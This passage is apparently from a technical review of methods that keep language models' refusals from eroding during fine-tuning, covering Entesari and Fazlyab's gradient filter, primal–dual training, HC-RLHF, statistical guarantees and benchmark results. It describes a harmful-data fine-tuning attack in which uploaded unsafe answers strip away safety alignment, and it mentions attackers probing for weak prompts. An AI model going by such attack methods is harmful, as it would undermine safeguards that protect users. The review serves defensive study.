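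That leaves too little room for batches of ten. When the true share of violations is 5%, the share in such a batch has a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible buffer. The buffer also doesn't help in a batch without degraded examples, where the gradient is zero and g + ρ is still negative. It only enlarges the corrections in batches that would be corrected anyway. With batches of 500, the standard deviation would be about 1 point, and a buffer of 0.02 would cover two standard deviations. Entesari and Fazlyab don't give the value of ρ used in their experiments.

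Other methods give firmer guarantees under noise, but their requirements are hard to meet in fine-tuning. Mestres and colleagues draw enough samples at each step that a safe model stays safe with a chosen probability. That probability applies to a single step, so the risk accumulates over training. If each of 2,000 steps independently kept the model safe with probability 99.9%, the model would stay safe through all of them only about 14% of the time.

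Sharifi, Wang and Fazlyab (2026), in *Anytime-Feasible Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization Under Gradient Uncertainty*, instead assume a known limit ε on the error in the gradient. They require

∇g · d + ε‖d‖ + κg + w‖d‖² ≤ 0

where ∇g is now the estimated gradient. The second term covers the worst possible error, and the last one, with a positive weight w, covers the curvature. A line search then shortens the step until the true value of g passes a check. In simulations of vehicles steering around obstacles, the method kept every iterate feasible despite noisy gradients, while its predecessor, which lacks the ε term, could fail near the boundary.

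The proof assumes exact values of g and a start strictly inside the permitted region. The reference model meets the starting condition, with g = −0.05 at the published settings. But computing g exactly requires scoring all 5,000 safety examples, or 500 batches of ten, each time the line search tries a step. The error limit, ε, is a bigger problem. When a batch gives an estimated gradient of zero, the error is as large as the true gradient, so ε must be at least that large. Hardly any movement near the boundary would then satisfy the condition, so this robust approach would need much larger safety batches.

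### AdamW instead of plain steps

Algorithm 1 changes the parameters by ηd, a plain gradient step, but the appendix to Entesari and Fazlyab's paper lists AdamW as the optimiser for every method. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. As a result, parameters with small gradients move by similar amounts to those with large ones.

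Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain how they combine the filter with AdamW. If the code passes the corrected direction to AdamW as an ordinary gradient, the step the model takes may not satisfy the filter's condition. A variant of the two-dimensional example shows this. With a constraint gradient of (0.8, 0.6) and g = 0, the filter turns the fine-tuning direction (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48), along which g doesn't rise. AdamW's first update changes both parameters by the same amount, keeping only the signs, so the model moves along (1, −1). The dot product of this direction with the constraint gradient is 0.2, so g rises. With the original gradient, (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation gives −0.2, so g falls further than the filter requires.

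Large corrections could also slow down learning the task. With κ = 100,000, a batch value of g = 0.05 and a constraint gradient of length 50, the correction has a length of about 100. If ordinary gradients have a length of about 1 and such a correction occurs in one step out of ten, the root mean square is about 32, and AdamW divides the ordinary gradients by that amount as well. The length of 50 is invented, so this only illustrates a possible mechanism. Someone with access to the training code could check it by logging the size of the corrections.

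One remedy is to compute the AdamW update first and then filter it. The derivation does not assume that u is a gradient, so the same formula applies to any update direction.

AdamW's momentum also delays the effect of a correction. At the published setting, the current gradient makes up only 10% of the running average, and the rest comes from earlier steps. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (Gao and Martínez, 2026) presents a filter for motion with momentum. The filter corrects the acceleration and limits how fast the parameters may approach the boundary. The proofs cover continuous motion, strongly convex objectives and convex permitted regions, so they don't extend to language models.

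### The primal–dual alternative

A developer can also enforce the constraint with a multiplier that carries over from one step to the next, as Safe RLHF does for expected cost. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, used such a primal–dual method to make language models forget selected data while limiting the loss on data they should retain. Applied to the chance constraint, each step has two parts:

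- change the parameters by −η(∇L + λ∇g), and
- replace λ by max(λ + η_λ g, 0), where η_λ is a separate learning rate for the multiplier.

While the constraint is violated, λ grows and training gives more weight to safety. When the constraint has slack, λ shrinks. The unlearning method keeps λ fixed for an initial period before starting these updates.

Like the primal–dual update, the gradient filter adds λ times a constraint gradient to the fine-tuning gradient, but it computes λ afresh at each step. The primal–dual multiplier adjusts more slowly. In the first two-dimensional example, λ = 0.6 keeps the model at the boundary. If the multiplier starts at zero, with η_λ = 0.1 and g staying at 0.05, it takes 120 steps to reach 0.6, and the model violates the constraint throughout.

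With small batches, however, a slow multiplier has an advantage because it adds up both positive and negative values of g, so batch errors largely cancel over many steps. If g is exactly 0 on the full dataset, the average change in λ is also zero as long as λ stays positive, whereas the filter keeps making corrections. A primal–dual multiplier effectively estimates the constraint from many batches, but the older batches were evaluated on earlier versions of the model.

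Entesari and Fazlyab compared the two methods by fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-4B on three tasks: sorting news articles by topic (AG News), school maths (GSM8K) and classifying film reviews (SST-2). The harmful score is the share of 700 test prompts whose answers a classifier flagged.

| Task | Method | Harmful score | 90th percentile of harm probability | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Filter | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.930 |
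| AG News | Primal–dual | 0.346 | 0.755 | 0.935 |
| GSM8K | Filter | 0.303 | 0.645 | 0.140 |
| GSM8K | Primal–dual | 0.380 | 0.802 | 0.155 |
| SST-2 | Filter | 0.317 | 0.684 | 0.940 |
| SST-2 | Primal–dual | 0.311 | 0.703 | 0.940 |

They describe the lower harm on AG News and GSM8K as consistent with the filter's guarantee of feasibility at every step. But that guarantee doesn't cover batches of ten, and the differences in harmful score are mostly small. On AG News the gap is about 15 prompts out of 700, and on SST-2 the primal–dual method does better by four prompts.

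The gap on GSM8K is larger, at 54 prompts, but the table doesn't include variation between seeds. In the main experiments, the filter's harmful score on this task had a standard deviation of 0.052 over three seeds, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.077. The filter's averages on GSM8K were also quite different in those experiments, with a harmful score of 0.360 and an accuracy of 0.267. Neither method learned any maths in this comparison, since the reference model already had an accuracy of 0.170. The percentiles favour the filter on all three tasks, which is some evidence for it, but a fair comparison would need several seeds per method.

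### Counting violations for the multiplier

When the loss isn't convex, as in language models, primal–dual training may in theory never settle and may instead oscillate between different solutions, as Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*.

For example, suppose training can reach only two good models. Model A has a task loss of 0.2 and violations on 10% of the safety examples. Model B has a task loss of 1.2 and no violations. With α = 5%, and using the true share of violations for simplicity, the combined objective is 0.2 + 0.05λ for A and 1.2 − 0.05λ for B. When λ is below 10, A has the lower value, but A violates the constraint, so λ rises. When λ is above 10, B has the lower value, and λ falls. Training alternates between A and B, and the final model depends on when it stops.

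Cotter and colleagues allow a solution that chooses at random between models for each request. If a coin toss decides between A and B, the expected share of violations is exactly 5%. They prove that, with one constraint, a mixture of at most two models can be nearly optimal and nearly feasible. The proof assumes a procedure that can solve each training problem well, and in practice they use stochastic gradient descent. A chatbot developer may not want the coin toss, because half of the requests would go to a model with twice the tolerated share of violations. Cotter and colleagues also tested methods that return a single model, but these have no guarantee.

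Their proxy-Lagrangian method updates the parameters using the surrogate's gradient, but updates λ using the true share of violations minus α. This is possible because only the parameters need a gradient, and it is useful even without the randomisation.

For the chance constraint, this would avoid much of the ramp's strictness. In the earlier case, where one of 20 safety examples degrades by 2 nats, the ramp average is 1.0, so a multiplier driven by the ramp keeps growing until training has undone most of that regression. The true share of violations is 5%, the tolerated value, so a multiplier driven by the count doesn't change. Likewise, if every example degrades by 0.01 nats, the ramp raises λ, while the count lowers it. With the count, α again means the largest tolerated share of violations, but the method loses the ramp's pressure against severe violations.

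The count requires no extra computation because the training code already computes Δ for each example in the batch. Entesari and Fazlyab didn't include this method in their comparison. Cotter and colleagues developed it for classifiers, with goals such as fairness between groups or limiting how often a new classifier's decisions differ from the old one's.

### Computing cost

The filter needs ∇L and ∇g separately, because λ depends on their dot product and on the length of ∇g. Each step therefore needs an extra forward and backward pass on the safety batch. The reference model adds little computation, since a developer can compute its losses on all the safety examples once, before training. Entesari and Fazlyab timed 25 training steps of Qwen-3.5-4B on an A100 graphics processor, comparing plain fine-tuning with their filter and three other defences. Lisa alternates between task and safety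 training, SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task gradient and an alignment gradient, and AsFT penalises updates that depart from the alignment direction.

| Method | Median time per step | Cost relative to plain fine-tuning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 137 ms | 1.00 | 14.5 GB |
| Lisa | 139 ms | 1.00 | 14.8 GB |
| Gradient filter | 282 ms | 2.01 | 16.7 GB |
| SafeGrad | 335 ms | 2.38 | 26.1 GB |
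| AsFT | 526 ms | 3.73 | 16.1 GB |

The relative training times match the ratios of examples processed per second. The median times would give slightly higher figures, such as 2.06 for the filter. The filter uses about 15% more memory than plain fine-tuning, whereas SafeGrad uses 80% more.

A primal–dual method takes less compute because λ is known before the step begins, so the code can add the two losses and run a single backward pass. Entesari and Fazlyab say that this reduces the running time to that of an ordinary penalty, though they give no measurement. Separate constraints for each category of harm would increase the compute the filter needs, since each constraint requires its own gradient.

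The filter adds little time at this scale. At the median speed, 2,000 steps take about 9 minutes with the filter and 5 minutes without it. This leaves room for a larger safety batch, which would reduce the noise directly. If the time for the extra pass grows in proportion to the batch size, the same 2,000 steps with 100 safety examples per step would take about 53 minutes in total. At a true violation share of 5%, the standard deviation of the batch's share of violations would fall from 6.9 to 2.2 percentage points, and only 0.6% of batches would contain no violation.

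## Guarantees for a model trained on the safety sample

Suppose the trained model has 200 violations on the 5,000 safety examples, or 4%. If the developer had chosen the model without using those examples, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it meets the 5% limit, since the exact binomial bound allows up to 224 violations. But the gradient filter used those examples to guide training, so 4% is no longer a fair estimate of the violation rate on new examples.

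### Overfitting the constraint

Choosing among models by their violation counts is enough to bias the chosen model's count, even if no model was trained on the safety sample. Suppose a developer has 50 models, each with violations on 10% of all possible safety examples, and tests them on the same 100 examples, allowing violations on at most 5%. Each model has a 5.8% chance of passing. If the models fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one passes is 95%. The developer would then release a model that passed the test but has twice the tolerated share of violations. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn against picking the most aggressively optimised candidate that still looks safe, because this favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated.

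Gradient descent makes the problem worse because each correction raises the probability of particular responses in the safety dataset. In the extreme case, a model could memorise all 5,000 responses and degrade on everything else, and its empirical share of regressions would still be zero.

Entesari and Fazlyab's setup has a second bias that works in the opposite direction. They used the same 5,000 pairs to align the reference model, in three passes, and then to enforce the constraint. The reference model's loss is therefore probably lower on these pairs than on similar unseen pairs, and fine-tuning may undo some of that advantage. Fresh pairs don't have this advantage, so their degradation could be smaller. It isn't obvious which bias is larger, but a developer could find out by computing Δ on fresh pairs.

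### Two different probabilities

A guarantee about new examples involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The tolerated share α is the largest fraction of examples that may be violations for a fixed model. The other probability, δ, limits how often an unlucky draw of the sample makes a model that exceeds α look acceptable.

If 100 developers each draw their own safety examples and test one model, with α = 5% and δ = 5%, then on average at most five will approve a model that exceeds the 5% limit. The guarantee doesn't limit how far those models exceed it.

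A small δ requires far fewer examples than a small α. With no violations in the sample, 59 examples are enough for α = δ = 5%. Dividing δ by 50 raises the number needed to 135, whereas dividing α by 50 raises it to 2,995.

Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint contains only α, so it limits the share on the safety dataset and not on other examples.

### Training at a stricter level

One way to allow for overfitting is to train with a lower tolerated share than the one the model must meet. Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, worked out how much lower it has to be. Their method is a form of sample average approximation, which replaces an unknown probability with its frequency in a sample before optimising.

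Let a be the share of violations allowed on the training sample, with a below α, and suppose that training can end in any of M different models. Take one model whose true share exceeds α. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it has a share of at most a on n independent examples is no more than

exp(−2n(α − a)²)

There are at most M such models, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

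n ≥ ln(M/δ) / (2(α − a)²)

With this many examples, every model that meets the stricter level on the sample also meets the real limit, with confidence 1 − δ. The result doesn't require convexity or an optimal model, so it suits fine-tuning, which rarely reaches an exact optimum.

The required sample size grows with the logarithm of M, the number of models. For α = 5%, a = 3% and δ = 5%, a single model needs 3,745 examples, a choice among 1,000 models needs 12,380, and a choice among a million needs 21,015. But M counts every model that training could have produced, not just those the developer saved. If each trained parameter is a 16-bit number, d parameters allow 2¹⁶ᵈ different models. The logarithm of that number is about 11.1 × d, so the sample size grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

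With 5,000 examples and a = 3%, the formula covers a choice between just two models. Much of this weakness comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Using the exact binomial probability in the same argument raises the number to about 25 billion, enough to cover every setting of two 16-bit parameters but not three. If the model has no violations on the sample, 5,000 examples cover 22 such parameters.

Luedtke and Ahmed's formula for choosing sample sizes would have made the problems in their experiments too large to solve, so they tried various values of a and n instead and checked each solution on new data. In one problem, a planner had to arrange shipments from 40 suppliers to 50 customers before knowing the demand, and all 50 demands had to be met with probability 95%. The table shows some of the results for the version with less variable demand. Each row covers ten runs, which they checked on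 250,000 fresh samples.

| Share allowed in the sample | Sample size | Average true share | Runs confirmed to meet 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 4.5% | 8 |
| 0% | 1,500 | 3.3% | 10 |
| 3.0% | 5,000 | 4.9% | 6 |
| 3.0% | 10,000 | 4.2% | 10 |
| 3.6% | 5,000 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 3.6% | 10,000 | 4.9% | 8 |

Overfitting was substantial even in this simple problem. With 5,000 samples, a limit of 3.6% in the sample led to a true share of 5.5%, and all ten runs failed.

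### The scenario approach

The first and second rows of the table, where the sample may contain no violations, are an example of the scenario approach. Calafiore and Campi developed it for problems in which every sampled constraint has to hold. Luedtke and Ahmed quote its original formula for the sample size:

n ≥ (2/α) ln(1/δ) + 2d + (2d/α) ln(2/α)

where d is the number of variables, or in fine-tuning the number of trained parameters.

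Demanding a perfect record on the sample makes the solution too cautious when n is large. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the planner to discard k of the n constraints by any rule, as long as the solution actually violates the discarded ones. The solution then has a true share of at most α with confidence 1 − δ if

C(k + d − 1, k) × P(K ≤ k + d − 1) ≤ δ

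where K is binomial with n draws and probability α. One of their examples fits a cubic curve to 2,000 points with a band around it, using five variables, and measures how narrow the band can be. When it has to contain every point, its width is 6.08, and new points fall outside with a probability of at most 1.7%. After discarding 90 points, or 4.5%, the width is 2.06 and the limit on the probability is 9.7%. The confidence is extremely high, with a δ of one in ten billion for each band.

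If no constraints are discarded, the condition is P(K ≤ d − 1) ≤ δ, which is the exact binomial test for a model with d − 1 violations. A model with d parameters and no violations on its training sample therefore gets the same guarantee as a model with d − 1 violations on a fresh sample. With 5,000 examples and α = δ = 5%, the test on a fresh sample allows up to 224 violations, so the scenario approach allows up to 225 parameters.

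The number of parameters matters in this way because of what Campi and Garatti call support constraints, the sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them and can have far fewer. The shipping problem has 2,000 variables, one for each pair of supplier and customer, and setting d = 2,000 would require more than 41,000 samples. But each customer's delivery depends only on the highest demand for that customer in the sample, so at most 50 samples affect the solution. With d = 50, the condition requires about 1,250 samples. This agrees well with the table, where eight of ten runs met the limit with 1,000 samples and all ten did with 1,500.

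### The scenario formula applied to a fine-tuned model

Entesari and Fazlyab don't train all of a model's parameters. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each original weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it. An adapter of rank 32 on a matrix with p inputs and q outputs has 32(p + q) parameters. In each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters modify three matrices, known as the query, key and value projections. The query projection has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the other two have 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs each. The total is

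32 × 32 × (8,192 + 5,120 + 5,120) = 18,874,368

or about 19 million trained parameters. The table gives the sample sizes that the different results require for α = δ = 5%.

| Method | Violations allowed in the sample | Needs convexity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation, 16-bit parameters | 3% | no | 260 billion |
| Sample average approximation, 16-bit parameters | none | no | 4.1 billion |
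| Scenario approach, original formula | none | yes | 2.8 billion |
| Scenario approach, Campi and Garatti's condition | none | yes | 378 million |
| Test on fresh examples | 25 | no | 700 |

The safety dataset has 5,000 examples. When the sample is smaller than the number of parameters, the binomial probability in Campi and Garatti's condition equals 1, so the result provides no guarantee.

Convexity fails as well. It would mean that if two models both keep a refusal's degradation below the threshold, so does any model whose parameters are an average of theirs. Neural networks don't have this property. Without it, even a small number of parameters doesn't prevent overfitting. In principle, a single number with unlimited precision could encode a list of all 5,000 sampled prompts in its digits. A model built to use this list could respond safely to those prompts and badly to every other one.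 (Luedtke and Ahmed's count of models avoids this problem because it assumes limited precision.)

These numbers are worst-case requirements, so they don't show that the fine-tuned models exceed the limit on new examples. Training a real adapter may overfit the constraint only slightly. But the theory can't rule out overfitting in advance, so the developer has to measure it.

### Testing on held-out examples

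As a simpler alternative, Luedtke and Ahmed recommend finding a candidate by any practical means, then counting its violations on a new sample. Because the new examples played no part in choosing the model, the binomial bounds for a fixed model apply, regardless of the number of parameters.

A test on 700 fresh examples confirms a 5% limit with 95% confidence if it finds at most 25 violations (3.6%). A model whose true share of violations is 5% would pass only 4.5% of the time. The test rejects many acceptable models, since a model with a true share of 4% passes only 32% of the time and one with 3% passes 84% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true share must be about 2.8% or lower. A developer who plans to use this test should therefore train to a stricter limit than 5%, for example by adding the buffer ρ to the constraint.

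The held-out examples need new prompts as well as new responses. A random split of the BeaverTails pairs would put responses to the same prompt on both sides, so the test would partly measure performance on prompts the model saw in training.

Entesari and Fazlyab's 700 held-out prompts don't provide such a test, because the harmful score depends on the model's own answers rather than Δ. To estimate the share of violations, they would have to pair fresh prompts with safe responses and compute Δ for each pair.

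### Why repeated testing weakens the guarantee

If a model fails the test, the developer will want to adjust the settings, train again and repeat the test. Each attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If every model has a true share just above the limit and each test has a 5% error probability, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is up to 40%.

As with separate tests for each category of harm, the developer can divide the error probability among the planned tests, so each of ten tests has a δ of 0.5%. With 700 examples, the highest passing count then falls from 25 to 20. A model with a true share of 3% passes a given test only 47% of the time instead of 84%.

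This correction works on a single held-out sample only if the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. The second model is then the one the developer would have trained after any failure, so it doesn't depend on the particular examples in the sample. A developer who looks at the violations and adds similar prompts to the safety dataset has started to train on the test sample, and needs a new one to get a valid result.

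A developer can test several models without dividing δ by fixing their order in advance, from the safest to the most strongly fine-tuned, and stopping at the first failure. For example, the developer could multiply the adapter's contribution by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and release the last version that passed. The developer can release a version that exceeds the limit only if the first such version in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, an unlucky early failure ends the search.

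### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds a held-out test into the training procedure. Its method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Thomas and co-authors introduced in 2019. Such an algorithm takes a dataset D and returns a model, subject to

P(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g is positive for unacceptable models and the probability is over the draw of D. In HC-RLHF, g is the expected cost of the model's answers, as in Safe RLHF, minus a limit. The algorithm has four steps:

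1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. On the training set, maximise the reward subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint: mean cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit.
3. Let the resulting model answer the prompts in the safety-test set, and compute an upper confidence bound on its expected cost with a t-test.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

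The pessimistic constraint makes the model more likely to pass the safety test, but the guarantee holds without it. K is the sum of two terms, each a multiple of the margin that a t-test would require. The researchers chose 4 times the margin for a training batch and 2 times the margin for the safety-test set. For example, with batches of 64 answers, a safety test of 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.69, nearly all of it from the first term because the batches are small. Training would then keep the mean cost 0.69 standard deviations below the limit, although the final test requires a margin of only 0.02.

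The algorithm can return an unacceptable model only if the upper bound was below the model's true expected cost, which happens with probability at most δ. "No Solution Found" is defined as acceptable because the developer can keep the old model.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure approves an unacceptable model, not the fraction of approved models that are unacceptable. If training always produced unacceptable models, a test with δ = 0.1 would approve at most one in ten of them. The guarantee would hold, but every approved model would be unacceptable.

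To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. With no failures in 30 runs, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just low enough to support the guarantee of at most 10%. Because every model passed, the experiment doesn't show how well the safety test detects models that exceed the limit.

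The second experiment used 72,000 prompts to train Llama-3.2-3B and another 4,000 for the safety test, with five cost limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. The experiment had only one run per limit. It also isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the statistics, because the pessimistic constraint amounts to a lower cost limit, and Safe RLHF might have done just as well with a lower limit.

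GPT-4 also compared how Llama-3.2-3B models trained with the two methods answered 100 new prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness on 46% of the prompts and Safe RLHF on 29%. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, since a stricter constraint can't raise the maximum achievable reward. It may come from differences between the two training runs.

### The same procedure for a share of violations

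A developer could use the same four steps for a chance constraint, because the share of violations is a mean and the proof works with any valid upper bound on a mean. The t-test would be a poor choice because it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only approximately true, and because, like other approximate intervals, it fails when the test set contains no violations. The exact binomial bound avoids both problems.

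During training, the developer applies the pessimistic constraint by lowering the tolerated share. With 700 test examples, a share of 2.8% would give a 90% chance of passing if there were no overfitting. The developer should aim somewhat lower to allow for overfitting.

The fallback is also more convincing than the one in HC-RLHF. If the fine-tuned model fails, the developer can return the reference model, which always satisfies the chance constraint but may not be safe in any other sense.

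### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also use held-out examples, but they adjust a setting instead of accepting or rejecting a finished model. In conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and co-authors published in 2024, the user has a setting that makes errors rarer as it increases, such as the number of labels a classifier may list for an image. The method picks the smallest value at which a slightly inflated error rate on n held-out examples is at most α. When each example is either an error or not, the condition is

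(number of errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

For n = 700 and α = 5%, the conformal method allows 34 errors, whereas the exact binomial test allows 25. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it has no separate δ. It limits the probability of an error on the next example, averaged over the held-out samples the user might have drawn. A procedure with a true error rate of 8% for half of the samples and 2% for the other half would meet a limit of 5%.

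In fine-tuning, the setting could be the factor that multiplies the adapter's contribution. But the degradation on an example may rise and then fall as the factor grows, and the standard proof requires the loss to change in only one direction. Prinster and colleagues extend the method to losses that rise and fall. Their version starts at the safe end and stops before the first setting whose risk estimate is too high. The guarantee requires smooth losses and a choice of setting that doesn't depend much on any single held-out example. A yes-or-no count of violations isn't smooth, so the ordered binomial tests described above seem easier to justify here.

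*Conformal Policy Control* itself leaves both models unchanged and controls the answers at the time of use. It requires a reference model known to be safe, an optimised model, and a record of how often the safe model's answers broke a rule. For each possible answer, it considers the ratio

probability under the optimised model / probability under the safe model

and caps this ratio at a value β. With β = 10, an answer that the safe model gives once in 1,000 attempts can appear about once in 100 at most. To apply the cap, the system draws answers and randomly rejects some of them, which takes extra computation for each request. A small β nearly reproduces the safe model, and a large one nearly reproduces the optimised model.

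For each β, the method estimates how often the new combination would break the rule by reweighting the safe model's past answers by the capped ratio. After a conservative adjustment to these estimates, it selects the most permissive β for which the estimates at that value and every stricter one stay within the tolerated risk. The developer can change the tolerated risk later without retraining either model.

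The logarithm of the ratio is the negative of the degradation Δ for that answer. A chance constraint limits how much less likely a fixed set of safe responses may become, while the cap limits how much more likely any answer may become, including harmful ones that nobody has written down. However, the cap limits the overall rate of rule-breaking and doesn't show whether answers to particular prompts have become worse. The cap also needs a safe starting model. The reference version of Llama-3.1-8B would not meet this requirement, because 79% of its answers were flagged as harmful.

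Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules. They used the extended form of risk control to limit false claims in the medical task. The policy-control results come from the other two tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbot refusals.

### When the prompts change

Every guarantee in this section assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test sample. The HC-RLHF paper states this assumption and explains that it may not hold, because harmful requests that were rare during training may become common and users may rephrase their requests to avoid detection. Conformal Policy Control accounts for changes in the model's own answers by computing the probability of each answer under both models. It can't do the same for changes in the prompts, because the distribution of future prompts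 is unknown.

A change in the mix of prompts can be enough to break the limit. Suppose 4% of the safety examples concern self-harm, and the model has violations on half of these but on only 2% of the others. The overall share is

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 3.9%

If self-harm prompts later make up 20% of the total, the share rises to 11.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Testing each category separately would reveal the problem before release.

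A developer can also leave room for moderate changes in the mix of prompts. If no kind of prompt becomes more than w times as common as in the test sample, the share of violations grows by a factor of at most w. To stay below 5% with w = 2, the developer has to confirm a limit of 2.5%, which allows 10 violations among 700 examples instead of 25. This margin doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for prompts that the model handles badly. A tolerated share of 5% leaves many such prompts to find, and an attacker who finds one can use it in every request.

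## What the experiments show

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the gradient filter against an attack on the training data. Some companies fine-tune a model on examples that a customer uploads, and the customer may include answers to dangerous requests, on purpose or by accident. The company controls the training procedure but doesn't know which examples are harmful. With ordinary training on all the examples, the model learns the customer's task but also learns to answer dangerous requests.

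### Models, data and measurements

The experiments used the open-weight models Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each downloaded model for three passes over the 5,000 safe BeaverTails pairs to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples. In the main experiments, 500 of these were BeaverTails prompts with unsafe answers, and the other 500 came from SST-2 (film reviews), AG News (news topics) or GSM8K (school maths). On the smallest model, they also tried harmful shares of 5%, 10% and 25%. They ran every fine-tuning configuration in these comparisons with three random seeds.

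The experiments didn't test fine-tuning on harmless data, so the results don't cover refusals that weaken during ordinary fine-tuning, although that problem is one of the stated reasons for the method.

In the safety test, each model answered 700 harmful BeaverTails prompts that it hadn't seen in training. A classifier published with BeaverTails gave each answer a probability for every category of harm, and the highest of these is the answer's harm probability. The harmful score (HS) is the fraction of answers with a harm probability above 0.4. Each task's accuracy comes from 200 test examples.

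With 700 prompts and an HS of 0.34, the standard error is about 0.018, or 12 to 13 prompts. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove this error because every run uses the same prompts. Comparisons between two models tested on the same prompts can be somewhat more precise, but calculating their exact error requires results for individual prompts, which the paper doesn't give.

### The rival defences

The main comparison includes plain fine-tuning and seven defences:

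- Vaccine perturbs the model's internal representations during the safety stage, so that later changes to them do less damage.
- Booster simulates a step of harmful training during the safety stage and penalises how much that step would lower the loss on harmful answers.
- Lisa alternates between task examples and safety examples, with a pull towards the reference model's parameters.
- SaLoRA works out safety-related directions from the safety data and keeps the fine-tuning update away from them.
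- SafeGrad removes the part of the task gradient that opposes a safety gradient.
- AsFT penalises updates at right angles to the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned version.
- SafeLoRA waits until training is over and then projects the update in selected layers onto a subspace associated with safety.

Some experiments test a modified version of a published method. *SaLoRA* (2025) describes a fixed module inside the network, computed from harmful prompts and their safe responses, but the version Entesari and Fazlyab test projects the safety direction out of the gradient at each step.

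SafeGrad is the closest relative of the filter. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute a task gradient and a safety gradient at each step. If the two have a negative dot product, they replace the task gradient with

g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

and then add the safety gradient itself. The projection is exactly what the gradient filter does when a constraint with gradient g_safe is at its limit. The safety loss is different, though. Yi and colleagues use the average distance (KL divergence) between the two models' output distributions on safety prompts. Their method also has no limit to enforce, so it pushes towards the reference model at every step, however small the drift.

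### Results with half the data harmful

The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-4B on two of the tasks. The rows below the reference model give means over three seeds.

| Method | HS, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | HS, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | 0.430 | 0.915 | 0.430 | 0.280 |
| Reference model | 0.350 | 0.940 | 0.350 | 0.170 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.546 | 0.973 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
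| Vaccine | 0.688 | 0.963 | 0.697 | 0.378 |
| Booster | 0.665 | 0.943 | 0.715 | 0.427 |
| Lisa | 0.489 | 0.968 | 0.532 | 0.290 |
| SaLoRA | 0.540 | 0.975 | 0.656 | 0.655 |
| SafeGrad | 0.445 | 0.967 | 0.495 | 0.542 |
| AsFT | 0.371 | 0.952 | 0.348 | 0.138 |
| SafeLoRA | 0.363 | 0.952 | 0.358 | 0.135 |
| Gradient filter | 0.340 | 0.957 | 0.360 | 0.267 |

The filter prevents most of the damage from the attack. On SST-2, the model gives harmful answers to about 382 of the 700 prompts after plain fine-tuning and to 238 after fine-tuning with the filter, compared with 245 for the reference model. The results on AG News are almost the same.

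On GSM8K, safety comes at a price. The filter holds HS at 0.360 instead of 0.637, but accuracy drops from 0.633 to 0.267.

SafeLoRA is sometimes safer than the filter. On Qwen-3.5-9B, it has a lower HS on all three tasks: 0.531 against 0.539 on SST-2, 0.509 against 0.536 on AG News, and 0.501 against 0.548 on GSM8K. It also takes less compute, because it patches a finished model, while the filter roughly doubles the time per training step. On Llama, the filter has the lowest HS on SST-2 and AG News, and SafeLoRA has the lowest on GSM8K.

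Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be judged by how much they improve task performance while keeping harm at the reference model's level, rather than by which has the lowest HS, because a constrained method is meant to maximise task performance within a safety limit. AsFT and SafeLoRA keep harm at that level, but they learn almost nothing on GSM8K and do about as well as the unchanged reference model.

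By this criterion the filter does best on GSM8K with all three models. Its accuracy exceeds the reference model's by 0.097 on Qwen-3.5-4B, 0.075 on Qwen-3.5-9B and 0.093 on Llama, whereas the largest gain from AsFT or SafeLoRA is 0.030. The filter's standard deviations between seeds range from 0.05 to 0.11, so any one of these gains could be luck, but it is encouraging that all three are positive.

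The two classification tasks provide little evidence about this because the reference models already do well on them. The main exception is Llama on SST-2, where the reference model has an accuracy of 0.830 and an HS of 0.786. The filter raises accuracy to 0.985 and lowers HS slightly, to 0.776. AsFT is nearly as good, with an accuracy of 0.982 and an HS of 0.800.

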